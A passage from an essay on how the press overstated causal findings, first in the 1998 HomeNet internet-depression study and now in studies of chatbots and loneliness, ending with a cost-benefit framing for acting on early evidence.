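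The explanation for the change also became simpler. According to *The Impact of Internet use*, Kraut's team suggested in the journal article that the participants might have matured or changed how they used the internet, or that the internet itself had changed. Smith's *Study: Net doesn't increase depression, after all*, a Linux.com item, quotes Kraut on the changes in the internet and in how people used it but does not mention maturation. The omission matters because if some unhappy teenagers simply grew up, the internet may have caused little of the original harm.

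Science News reported that after up to three years the heaviest users in the original households were the happiest and had the most social contacts. The follow-up did find that depression fell with heavier use, but it found no overall effect on the size of people's social circles. The magazine also attributed the difference between introverts and extraverts to these households, but that finding came from the second sample. It did quote Kraut's warning that it was "premature to make any sweeping statements".

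### Chatbot findings in the news

Reports on chatbots have made some of the same mistakes, though the causal words have come from different people in different cases.

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI wrote about a survey of Character.AI users under a suitably tentative headline, *AI companions may worsen loneliness for vulnerable users*. In the text below it, the institute is less cautious, writing that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse", and that people with few friends felt lonelier after seeking emotional support from a chatbot. But the researchers surveyed users only once, so they could not compare how anyone felt before and after, and they measured general wellbeing, with loneliness as only one part. Further down, the institute correctly describes the results as correlations.

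Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the survey, did the same as the press office, saying that "in many cases, people actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". A journalist who repeated that sentence would quote a scientist accurately but still mislead readers about what the survey could show.

Folk and Dunn called the results of their year-long panel study "initial evidence" that social use of chatbots "may, over time, exacerbate feelings of loneliness". They used a causal word, "exacerbate", but qualified it with "may". Journalists or their editors dropped that qualification and told readers that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier" in the headline of The Star's *Lonely?*, an article syndicated from the magazine Inc.

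The article also reports that people felt less socially connected after using chatbots more, although the study found no significant link between the two. It mentions the researchers' caution, but only several paragraphs after telling readers that the answer was "a pretty clear no". It then cites the trial in which students texted either a classmate or a chatbot. Loneliness fell slightly even in the chatbot group, which is hard to reconcile with the headline.

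The French trial is different because it randomly assigned people to hold daily personal conversations with AI, which justifies causal language about its result. The Fortune headline on Osmonbekov's article, that chatting to a bot "won't cure loneliness", is milder than the trial's finding. A photo caption in the article is broader, citing experts as saying that talking to chatbots increases loneliness, but the trial tested only conversations that researchers had requested. Osmonbekov also mentions a loneliness researcher who warned that AI would make the problem worse and cited a study in which students with a chatbot showed no drop in loneliness, but that result is not evidence of harm.

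Claims of benefit have gone through the same process. De Freitas and colleagues titled their 2024 working paper *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, choosing the causal word "reduce" themselves. Their experiments were randomised, so the word is fair for the relief people felt after a fifteen-minute conversation. But someone who saw only the title would probably expect a chatbot to make a lonely person less lonely for good. The researchers later specified in the abstract that the relief was momentary, though more people see a title than an abstract.

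Osmonbekov likewise counts the New York pilot with older adults among the "real-world results" of research on AI and loneliness, but a fall in average loneliness is no better evidence of benefit in that pilot than it was in HomeNet. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had already argued, without waiting for trials, that chatbots could help people who want more social connection. Osmonbekov calls the French trial one of the largest causal tests of that idea.

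### Acting early or waiting

Critics of the 1998 study also worried about its effects on policy and industry. Caruso recalled that in 1995 Marty Rimm, a student at the same university, had published a study purporting to show that pornography had overrun the internet. Other researchers quickly discredited it, but the furor helped bring about the Communications Decency Act. The Supreme Court later struck down the act's limits on indecent material. Donna Hoffman feared that politicians would use HomeNet similarly, for instance in disputes over funding internet access in schools and libraries. Zinberg expected serious consequences for the technology industry if people accepted the results as fact. Neither Hoffman nor Zinberg named a decision that HomeNet had already influenced.

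The HomeNet team gave advice but also urged restraint. It suggested that the government consider online homework sessions as part of its programme to connect schools, because they would strengthen existing friendships. Kraut had limited how much his children used the computer, but he said that researchers needed to understand what caused the harm before anyone recommended policies. His colleague William Scherlis said it would be an overreaction to stop using the internet, because the educational benefits would stop too.

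Waiting can also do harm when a technology spreads quickly. Science News reported that 5% of American households had internet access in 1995 and about half had it by the time the revision appeared in a journal in 2002. Millions of families went online during those seven years, and they would have been at risk if heavy use had been making people lonelier. Chatbots have spread at least as fast among the young. The Star cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a non-profit that studies children's use of media, in which 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once.

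How good the evidence needs to be depends on what someone proposes to do with it. Suppose a measure costs each user $c$ in lost benefits, and prevents a harm of $h$ if the early finding is right. If the probability that it is right is $p$, the measure is worth taking when

$$p\,h > c \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{c}{h}$$

Suppose the harm is 10 units. Moving the family computer into the living room might have a downside of 1 unit, so it would be worth doing if the finding had more than a 10% chance of being right. Halving everyone's use might have a downside of 6 units, so the chance would need to be above 60%. These numbers are invented, and people will disagree about the real ones, but the 1998 evidence could reasonably have justified the first measure without the second.

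The same calculation applies to early reports of benefit. A health service that buys chatbots for isolated older people because of a pilot study may be spending money that would otherwise have paid for people to visit them.

An average can also obscure which users are harmed. Stanford researchers who surveyed Character.AI users suggest limiting how long people can use companion chatbots, or directing users to human support when their conversations indicate they need it. If people use chatbots because they are lonely, a time limit could take away some comfort without replacing it. Directing them to a person who can help would be useful whether the chatbot was causing or easing their loneliness, provided someone was available.

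Policymakers and companies can act early and still gather better evidence. Kiesler noted in 1998 that society routinely evaluates medical technologies and educational programmes, and she wanted the same for what she called "the massive social intervention called the Internet". For example, a company planning a nightly time limit could introduce it for a random half of its adult users first and ask both halves about their loneliness three months later.
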